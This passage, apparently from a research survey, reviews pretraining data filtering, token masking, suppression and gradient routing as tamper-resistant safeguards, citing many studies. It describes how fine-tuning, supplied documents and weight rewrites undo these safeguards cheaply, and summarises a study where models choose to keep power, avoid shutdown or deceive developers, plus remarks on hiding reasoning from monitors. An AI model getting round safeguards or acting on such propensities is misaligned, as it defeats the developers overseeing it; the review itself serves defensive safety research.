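EleutherAI calls this tamper resistance rather than robustness because enough good data would eventually teach a filtered model the subject. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, compared with roughly 15,600 chip-hours to pretrain one model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain than the compute. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and they contain only a fairly harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Creţu and colleagues' formula counts the time spent finding and checking such data towards t₁. However, the WMDP papers have already been collected, and a single group that collected the equivalent for a real weapon could likewise save everyone else the work.

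In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the result and conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance of its own. Models with different weights can give exactly the same answers yet learn at different speeds. The researchers rewrote the weights of the filtered Deep Ignorance model without changing its answers, and it then learned a set of training questions about as fast as the unfiltered model. Another rewrite made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

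But their runs lasted only 293 updates, and the rewritten filtered model still seemed to do somewhat worse on questions it hadn't trained on. That difference is uncertain too, with only three runs per model. The experiment is good evidence that the speed of one attack is a poor measure of what a model contains, but it doesn't show whether the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found after 10,000 steps would also close.

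Rosati and colleagues also prove that no measure of the information in a released model can by itself guarantee slow recovery, even when the filter has removed every document it was meant to.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by having another model rewrite the hazardous papers with the facts changed, then adding the rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly on one test, but on others it often raised the model's score. They suspect that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the field to guess better.

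### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The questions required little more than the ability to read scientific English, which the filtered models had learned from other text.

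Circuit breaking works better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards mostly failed to answer even when the supplied text contained the answer. But none withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning, which undoes the circuit breaking, with supplied text, which provides the missing knowledge.

How much this matters depends on what the person already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the documents could read them without a model. That is a fair reply when a single abstract contains the answer, but it is less convincing when a model can search hundreds of papers and explain them to someone who couldn't have understood them alone.

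The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. It could train one filtered model for everyone and connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. Filtering also makes the company's monitors more effective. Rathi and Radford note that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about a dangerous task at length, which gives a classifier more text to examine.

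### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving biology. Their classifier found medical words in 77 per cent of the documents in their web data. When they classified whole documents, 18 per cent counted as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents did. A document filter would remove the non-medical half as well, and would miss medical sentences in documents about other subjects.

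They therefore filtered single tokens. Summed over the tokens x_t of a text, the training loss becomes

L = Σ_t m_t × (−log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

where m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. If a sentence about a nurse's day contains the words "insert the catheter", the model gets no credit for predicting them, but it still learns from the rest of the sentence. This is masking. The model reads the medical words, so it may pick up something about them from their context. In the stricter version, removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

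Token filtering did better than document filtering at every strength tested. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models trained on token-filtered data kept more of their biology knowledge.

To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford measure the damage from filtering as a slowdown in training. If a model trained on filtered data needs compute C_f to reach a given loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs a smaller amount C_b, the slowdown is C_f / C_b. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. It grew with size for both methods across six model sizes, starting at 61 million weights.

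The protection is weaker than a 7,000-fold slowdown suggests. The number is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), for instance, where C is the amount of computing, a loss only 56 per cent higher corresponds to a 7,000-fold slowdown. The figure also describes someone who keeps training on the filtered data, which contain hardly any medicine, whereas an attacker would use medical text.

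The models' answers give a better idea of what they lacked. A model trained with masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it compared temperatures below freezing. A model trained with document filtering at least connected botulism with food, though it named the wrong bacteria as the cause.

Rathi and Radford then ran their relearning test on the filtered models and on an unfiltered model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also found filtering harder to undo than unlearning, and they went on to add active suppression to filtering.

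This comparison bears directly on the argument against downstream safety. Filtering works better, but how much better depends heavily on the kind of filter. A factor of 1.5 is surprisingly small, because O'Brien and colleagues also filtered documents, and their models outlasted models with circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten.

Rathi and Radford's measure of recovery probably explains some of the difference. RMU started with a far higher loss on medical text than any filtered model, but most of that disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. They counted tokens until the model fully matched the unfiltered one, which includes the slow last stretch that both RMU and filtered models go through. An attacker who needs only most of the knowledge would find RMU much easier to undo than the factor of 1.5 suggests.

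### Refusing a subject the model never learned

Some researchers worry that filtering makes a model harder to control. A model trained without information about nerve agents might fail to identify a question about them as one it should decline. Earlier studies of toxic language gave this view some support.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse questions about health and answer ordinary ones, then asked each model new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused hardly any more of the ordinary ones. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

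A model only has to recognise a subject to refuse requests about it. Probes on the filtered models could still identify medical words, and on the larger models they did so almost as well as probes on unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to distinguish words they have trained on from words they haven't. If so, filtering makes refusal easier, because everything the model should decline looks unfamiliar in the same way.

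If all medicine looks equally unfamiliar to the model, as this explanation holds, the model should also struggle to tell one branch from another. Probes on small models trained with token filtering were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both subjects could probably not train the model to refuse questions about one and discuss the other. The refusal tests also used straightforward questions from the public, so they don't show how the models would respond to a disguised request.

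A failure to refuse a request for dangerous knowledge matters less when the model lacks that knowledge. It can matter more for ordinary users, though, because someone with food poisoning might believe the model's wrong answer.

### Errors in the labels

Filtering depends on finding the right text to remove. To label medical tokens, Rathi and Radford started from Gemma 2, a language model that already encodes medicine. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features, picked out 600 related to medicine, and labelled a token as medical when it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that weakly activated one of these features, so that the filter would catch whole phrases. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, because running Gemma over all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute.

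Keeping a concept out of one model can require another model that encodes it. Rathi and Radford relied on models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a company training the world's most capable model wouldn't have a better one to label its data.

The final classifier still disagreed with about 11 per cent of the labels. To test the effect of such errors, the researchers reversed some of its decisions at random. When errors were rare, even a few more made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, which removes more of both the unwanted text and everything else. This harms larger models less because they can learn the other subjects from fewer examples, but the most aggressive filters made all the models worse.

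A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents learned to pick out medical tokens almost as well as one trained on precise labels for single tokens.

A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after pretraining has no easy way to fix it. When Rathi and Radford started masking only after 40 per cent of training, filtering was about ten times less effective, in models of up to 521 million weights. Pretraining each model took O'Brien and colleagues about five days on 128 chips, and repeating pretraining would take far longer for a large commercial model. Adding missing knowledge later is easier. A company can pretrain on filtered data, release that model to the public, and continue training a copy on the missing subject for trusted users. Developers therefore have a reason to filter too much rather than too little when in doubt.

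### What companies report

In 2025 Anthropic tested filtering on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gets 25 per cent, the filter removed

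(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

or a third of the model's lead over guessing. General knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant drop.

By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the lead when the options were shown. The two results aren't closely comparable because the models, data and questions all differ. Anthropic's unfiltered model also knew little about the subject, and Chen and colleagues describe it only as medium-sized. They left tests of resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

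Their choice of classifier shows that a convenient test set can mislead. They compared six methods on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag, did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it to check only the documents the small model had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data should have done worse on weapons questions, but they did slightly better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents, and they used the small classifier alone.

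O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. In February 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading companies use basic filtering for safety, citing documents from 2024 and 2025. Developers of biological models are more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. According to the same paper, nobody had tested how well such filtering withstands tampering in these models.

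Outsiders cannot judge how much protection filtering gives language models because too little detail about the models is available. This also makes abuse of filtering harder to notice. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political views. A model trained without this material could not be prompted into recalling it, which is the same property that makes filtering attractive for safety.

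### Whether the protection lasts as models improve

The filtered models in these studies were small, and those in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend might reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied this mostly with chess. They trained models on records of games, but gave them no credit for predicting moves made when the king was in check, much as in masking. For this skill they found a simple rule. If a fraction f of the training signal remains, the odds that the model picks a legal reply rather than one that leaves the king in danger are

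odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to a model with the full signal and odds(0) to a model with none, both equally good at the rest of chess. Suppose these are 20 to 1 and 1 to 1, or 95 and 50 per cent. A filter that lets a tenth of the signal through gives odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 to 1, or 74 per cent. Missing a tenth of the material therefore restores more than half of the lost accuracy in this example.

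The rule also held fairly well for the capitals of countries in a model with seven billion parameters. It was less accurate for several other skills unless the researchers fitted it to each one.

Marosi and Antal then restored the missing signal at different points in training. When they started from the most advanced version of each model, it relearned the skill with less than 1 per cent of the tokens a new model would need. Counting a short warm-up without examples of the skill, the figure was 3 to 7.5 per cent. As a control, they taught the same models a scrambled rule that was just as hard for a new model to learn as the real one. The scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real rule. Training on the rest of chess had evidently prepared the models for the real rule in particular, as well as making them faster learners.

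The better a model was at everything else, the less it took to restore the removed knowledge. The researchers also removed 97 per cent of the material on the programming language Rust from the training text of a seven-billion-parameter model, and the model regained the language in the same way.

This fits both trends that Rathi and Radford reported. As models improve, a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one on the missing subject, so filtering looks more effective, but catching up takes a smaller share of the original training. Marosi and Antal put that share at less than 0.2 per cent of the pretraining tokens in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and it shrank as the models grew. The unlearning method RMU weakened even faster with size, so filtering kept its advantage over unlearning. But neither comparison suggests that filtering out a fixed amount of medical text will delay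 a determined attacker for longer as models get better.

The protection from filtering probably fades faster for skills that a model can infer from what it still knows than for specific details that it can't. A model that knows how the chess pieces move can nearly work out how to answer a check. The exact quantities in a laboratory procedure are more like the scrambled rule, because little else in the training data would suggest them.

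## Where data filtering falls short: composed concepts and learned behaviour

Hazardous biology is well suited to data filtering because it consists largely of specialised facts. Many other harms that developers want to prevent combine ordinary concepts found throughout the training data, or are behaviours that require no special knowledge.

### Removing one half of a combination

Child sexual abuse material is the most serious example of a harmful combination. An image generator trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them, even if its training data included no abuse material. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

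Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether this works. They chose to filter out children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, as a stand-in. The filter removed images of children but left glasses in the training data, as it would leave adult content in a real dataset.

Their definition of security is a game borrowed from cryptography. The attacker may modify the model and then decides how to prompt it. The model makes one picture, and the attacker wins if a judge finds the target in it. In this study the judges were human raters. The probability of winning a single round is r, and the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of success, Q, is the smallest n for which

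1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The game can show that a defence is weak but can't prove that it is strong, because nobody can calculate r for every possible attacker. A result covers only the strategies researchers have tried.

A filter that removes pictures of children must first detect them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors, which looked at the picture, its caption or both. The best one found 93.9 per cent of the pictures of children in a hand-labelled sample, but it also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures of people that contained no child. In a collection of 2.3 million captioned web images, it removed 27 per cent of the images, although only about 7 per cent showed a child, and still left roughly 9,800 pictures of children. It missed more in a second collection, of 34 million images with faces, leaving about 519,000.

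The researchers then trained a filtered and an unfiltered generator on each collection, using the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.x. Filtering made the target only slightly harder to produce. With ordinary prompts, Q was 12 for the filtered model trained on the smaller collection and 9 for the filtered model trained on the larger one. When a program improved the prompts, these numbers fell to 9 and 7.

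A Q of 12 implies that r was between about 0.22 and 0.24. With r = 0.23, for example, 11 attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.77¹¹ = 0.944

and 12 attempts with probability

1 − 0.77¹² = 0.957

Nearly one picture in four still showed the target after a filter had removed 94 per cent of the relevant images. If each picture takes ten seconds to make and check, meeting the twenty-year standard that Creţu and colleagues use as an example would require a Q of about 63 million and a success rate below one in 20 million.

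Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After a short round of training on 1,000 pictures of children, the filtered model from the smaller collection needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the other filtered model needed no more. The filter still had some effect on how old the children looked. Raters put their average age at about 15 in the filtered models' pictures before fine-tuning and 10 or 11 after it, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models. Another form of fine-tuning, which teaches a generator to draw one particular person, worked as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones.

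These figures are for glasses. The real case is more complex, so its figures could be higher or lower. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to do worse in commercial models, because a detector of the same quality would miss far more pictures in a collection of billions, and a better generator can learn more from each one.

### The frozen encoder and perfect filtering

Only the U-Net in these experiments learned from filtered data. Following standard practice, the researchers kept the text encoder frozen with OpenAI's weights, and OpenAI had not filtered children out of its training data. The encoder therefore still produced informative vectors for "child" and dozens of related words, and the U-Net had several thousand remaining pictures from which to learn what those vectors meant. The experiment is a fair test of what companies do when they filter a generator's training images, but a weaker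 test of the claim that safety has to come before pretraining, because one of the two pretrained networks had already learned the concept.

Creţu and colleagues tested what a perfect filter would achieve by choosing a concept that no part of the model had encountered. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022, and Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon that first appeared that November. No prompt they tried produced the character, including 20 detailed descriptions run five times each. After they fine-tuned the U-Net on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, the model could draw it wearing glasses.

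The character's name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, so the frozen text encoder may have helped by placing the name near cats. The researchers checked this by scrambling the letters. With the scrambled name, fine-tuning the U-Net alone taught the model to draw the character, for example in a forest, but not to put glasses on it reliably. When they fine-tuned the text encoder as well, 85 out of 100 pictures showed the character with glasses, compared with 87 for the real name. A new concept seems easier to combine with others when the encoder has already learned something about the word used for it, but a little extra training can make up for the lack of that earlier learning.

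In this test, perfect filtering fully protected against someone who could only send prompts, at least for this character and these prompts. It did not stop someone with the weights, who needed only a few hundred pictures to teach the model the character. But a cartoon cat is easy to learn for a model that has seen many cats and many cartoons. The researchers also did not compare this model with one that had learned the character and then had it erased, and the case for acting early depends on that comparison. The test therefore shows that teaching a model a missing visual concept takes little effort, but not whether restoring an erased one takes even less.

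### What else the filter removed

Children appear in pictures of many other things, so filtering them out also changes how a model draws those things. Creţu and colleagues prompted each model 50 times with the single words "playground", "mother" and "woman". With the collection of faces, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds with a face in them show a child. Its pictures of women and mothers looked less like photographs and more like paintings, and with both collections the mothers looked older.

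A standard measure of overall image quality did not reflect most of these problems and changed significantly in only two of the comparisons. The researchers also tried detectors that flagged fewer harmless pictures. Filtering the collection of faces with these detectors corrected the age of the mothers and the style of the pictures of women. Filtering the other collection with them made playgrounds harder to draw and the pictures of mothers less photographic, which the stricter filter had not done there.

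A developer could instead remove all images of people from the training data. OpenAI did this with an early image generator called GLIDE, and its researchers could not get the model to draw people, but few customers would want a model with that limitation. For a company that keeps its weights private, a modest increase in Q might still be useful alongside filters on prompts and outputs, but Creţu and colleagues did not test data filtering together with other defences.

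### Training only on safe text

Whether a language model insults people or agrees to help with a crime depends more on its propensity, meaning how it tends to behave, than on what it knows. Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data hoping to improve this behaviour, but two studies from 2025 found that filtering can make it worse.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used the ratings to build different training sets for models with 1.7 billion weights. After pretraining, every model received the same refusal training, and almost all harmful requests then failed. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems and tried the requests again.

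| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why such requests are harmful | 23.0% |

The model trained on only the safest text lost its refusals slightly more than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it never learned to recognise harmful material and so had little basis for refusing. The strictest filter also discards a lot of ordinary information, which might explain some of the five-point difference. The improvement from adding rewritten text is larger and harder to attribute to other causes. It suggests that a model benefits from training on text about harmful subjects when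 the text makes clear what is wrong with them.

To get the study's best result, 8.3 per cent, the researchers also inserted a warning marker into harmful text during pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. The search is a downstream step that anyone with the weights can leave out, but introducing the marker during pretraining still mattered. When the researchers taught it to the model only in fine-tuning, about 30 per cent of requests succeeded after the mathematics.

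### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text to clean data. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on a cleaned collection of web pages and text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Every model received the same amount of clean text, while the 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 per cent.

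They expected the toxic text to help because of how networks store rare concepts. A network usually represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement score of at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. Features in the trained networks typically scored around 0.8. A feature with little training data scored higher, and its score fell towards the others' as the researchers gave it more data.

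Entanglement matters when a developer suppresses a feature by steering, which means shifting the activations along the feature's direction while the model runs. Moving 5 units against a toxic direction also moves a harmless feature by 4 units if their overlap is 0.8, but by only 2 if it is 0.4. A model that has seen more toxic text should have a toxic direction that overlaps less with other features, so steering should damage the model less.

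The results for the language models mostly fit this. The toxicity scores in the table are for prompts about minority groups and use a scale from 0 to 100. A higher prediction loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, none | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
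| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the model trained with toxic text, but it also did a lot of damage. Weak steering of that model is a fairer comparison, and it gave lower toxicity and lower loss than strong steering of the clean model. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the clean model needed medium steering to match the toxicity of the other model under weak steering, and had a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.65.

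Toxic text in the training data also helped with preference training, which brought toxicity down to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10 per cent toxic text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was less than two points. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with optimised prompts, which succeeded 46 per cent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 per cent on the other. With only 200 prompts, that difference could easily be chance. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when toxic text made up 10 per cent of the training data, and rose again beyond that.

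A company that steers its own model and keeps the weights private may well be better off having trained it on some toxic text. But if the model can be downloaded, anyone who does so can switch the steering off, leaving a model that scores 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. Filtering also achieved little here, since the clean model still continued many of the prompts offensively despite having seen almost no toxic text in training.

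### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

To reconcile these findings with their own success at filtering biology data, O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. A scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them usually can't infer it. Toxicity and compliance don't depend on any particular document. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and it can comply with a harmful request because it has learned to comply with requests in general.

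They call this speculation, but they add some evidence. When they attacked several models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measure success. Knowledge tests count correct answers, while compliance tests often measure whether the model tries to help. A filtered model that agrees to explain a weapon but gets everything wrong would therefore look safe on a knowledge test and unsafe on a compliance test. The toxicity studies don't have this problem, because offensive text is harmful whether or not it is accurate.

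In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave them questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action would help an AI keep its power, avoid being shut down or deceive its developers.

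| Pretraining data | Bad action chosen, main questions | Bad action chosen, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1 per cent of the training text and covered situations like those in the main questions, but not those in the held-out ones.

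Filtering lowered the rate on both sets, so it can change a propensity, and the hypothesis is too strong as a general rule. But adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added stories describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no such decisions. Maini and colleagues found something similar with rewritten text.

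The questions are a limited measure of behaviour. Choosing at random would pick the bad action 50 per cent of the time, so the unfiltered model had close to no preference. The models were also too weak to carry out the actions they chose. But the difference between them persisted after both received the same refusal and preference training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the good stories chose it 9 per cent of the time.

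Timing mattered less than we would expect from the argument for early safety. One model was trained on the good stories only in a short extra round after pretraining. After the later safety training, it chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on such stories throughout. For this behaviour, a developer could start from a finished model and get most of the benefit. However, the good stories did not stop models that were fine-tuned to do something narrowly unsafe from sometimes behaving badly in general.

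Filtering may also have helped for a reason consistent with the hypothesis. A model that answers as "an AI assistant" relies on what it has read about how such assistants act. This is a kind of knowledge about a character, and filtering out the text removes some of it. Toxicity doesn't depend on one character in the same way.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the choice of pretraining data as a powerful influence on both capabilities and propensities. The two positions are compatible, since choosing data includes adding text as well as removing it.

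Some bad behaviour does need precise knowledge. A model would be better at hiding its reasoning from a monitor if its training data had explained how monitors work. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material on how developers test models and monitor their reasoning, and Tice and colleagues also expect filtering to remain useful for this kind of knowledge. If the hypothesis is right, filtering for behaviour should work best in these cases, but neither group has tested this.

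### Biological models trained without viral data

With biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3-open, the concern is again harmful knowledge, and their developers left certain viral data out of training. Anyone can download these models, so the protection has to survive fine-tuning.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights from scratch, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins were clearly worse at predicting them, but their performance on other proteins hardly changed.

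The gap on viral proteins widened as the models got larger. On one standard task, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much from being larger as the unfiltered ones did on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. The exclusion therefore worked as a way of keeping a capability out of a model, and it worked better in larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found with medicine.

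Fine-tuning the filtered models on the excluded data restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. These tests measure prediction, and the researchers stress that nobody yet knows how to translate such scores into a risk of harm.

Larger protein models took more training to recover. Measured on the models' basic training task, recovery also took a larger share of the original training data as the models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank for language models. The larger protein models learned faster from each example, but they had a larger gap to close. Because the protein researchers trained only one model of each kind, and measured the largest at only a few points during recovery, it is too early to say which trend will hold for much larger models.

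ESM3-open was trained on no viral sequences, but its representations still distinguish the omitted subject, as do those of the language models trained without medicine. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on ESM3-open's representations can separate viral proteins from cellular ones. A company running such a model on its own servers could use a probe like this to detect requests involving viruses.

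Recovering filtered knowledge may cost little for language models too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, provided that someone already had suitable text. Finding that text may be the harder part, whereas most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases.

Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or the models. Their results give some reason to think data controls could work. Leaving out some groups of viruses had little effect on how well a model handled the others, so a model seems to need data from a group to do well on it. But controls can't recall sequences that are already public, so they would mainly protect unpublished data.

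## Shaping the representation while it forms

A developer can use harmful documents during pretraining to push a model away from a subject, or to confine what the model learns about it to weights that the developer later deletes. After pretraining, a developer can also train a new network to copy only the old one's acceptable behaviour. These methods are alternatives to filtering harmful documents out of the training data and to patching the finished model.

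### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi developed DETER, a method that adds active suppression to filtering. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a harmful concept. They used a classifier to rank web documents by how medical they were, then removed the highest-ranked ones until they had taken out 20 per cent of the tokens. They set aside the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression.

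The model trains normally on the filtered text for 50 steps. It then takes one step of gradient ascent to make the medical text harder to predict. In its simplest form, the step is

θ_new = θ + cη∇L_medical

where η is the current learning rate, ∇L_medical is the gradient of the prediction loss on medical text, and c sets the strength of the suppression. Another 50 ordinary steps follow, and the cycle repeats until pretraining ends. The ordinary steps keep repairing the general damage that gradient ascent does, and the filtered text gives the model little help in relearning medicine. The extra steps add about 2 per cent to the computing.

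Each update also depends on a running record of earlier gradients, and DETER keeps separate records for the two kinds of step. In a test with a shared record, suppression looked far stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The loss on biology abstracts also rose by 25.6 with the shared record, compared with 0.57 with separate records.

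To measure recovery, the researchers ran Rathi and Radford's relearning test with papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. The table shows how many tokens, in millions, each model needed to match the unfiltered one. Here the researchers applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, to the filtered model, so its figures include the effect of filtering.

| Weights in the model | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
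|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, undoing suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone, compared with 3 times in the smallest. The timing of suppression seems to matter more than the loss function. In a model with 521 million weights, recovery after gradient ascent on the same documents at the end of pretraining took only 1.06 times as much text as recovery after filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining raised this to 13.5 times, with about the same increase in general loss.

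Suppression beat filtering by a surprisingly large margin, since the filtered model had never trained on the removed documents either. Suppression may cancel some of what a model learns from medical text that the filter missed. It also taught the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly, and fine-tuning had to reverse this first. Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed text was 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, while the suppressed model's was 8.04 above. An attacker may be able to avoid this extra step by rewriting the weights, as Rosati and colleagues did with a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi chose the best learning rate against each model, but they did not try every way of tampering.

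In the largest model, suppression raised loss on general text by only 0.01 over the unfiltered model. It raised loss on biology exam questions by 0.59, more than filtering alone (0.44) but less than token filtering (1.01) or RMU (1.13). In the smallest model, suppression harmed performance on biology the most of the four methods.

The protection is weak in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of the text that the largest model trained on, and an attacker can train on them in about 51 steps. When the researchers continued training to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, but no longer worse than the one with token filtering.

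### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights learn from which examples. Ordinary training changes a weight w by subtracting a multiple of its gradient g. Gradient routing, in its simplest form, also multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which depends on the example:

w_new = w − ηmg

An example updates a weight as usual if m is 1 and doesn't change it if m is 0. For text about viruses, a developer can set m to 0 for every weight outside a reserved region. The whole network still helps predict that text, but only the reserved region learns from it.

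To remove a capability, the researchers add neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing the unwanted text to those neurons, and then delete them. A little ordinary training repairs the damage from the deletion.

Routing and filtering both need labels for the unwanted text. Filtering is simpler, but routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete. Training on the labelled documents builds useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons are also active on similar unlabelled documents, so the model already predicts these fairly well, and the other neurons have less error left to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations. That number also came to influence unrouted words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

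One experiment compared ways to remove a subject from a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the data. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed the subject better than filtering. With complete labels, filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining on 64 such stories, and routing did only about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage routing did to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text routed.

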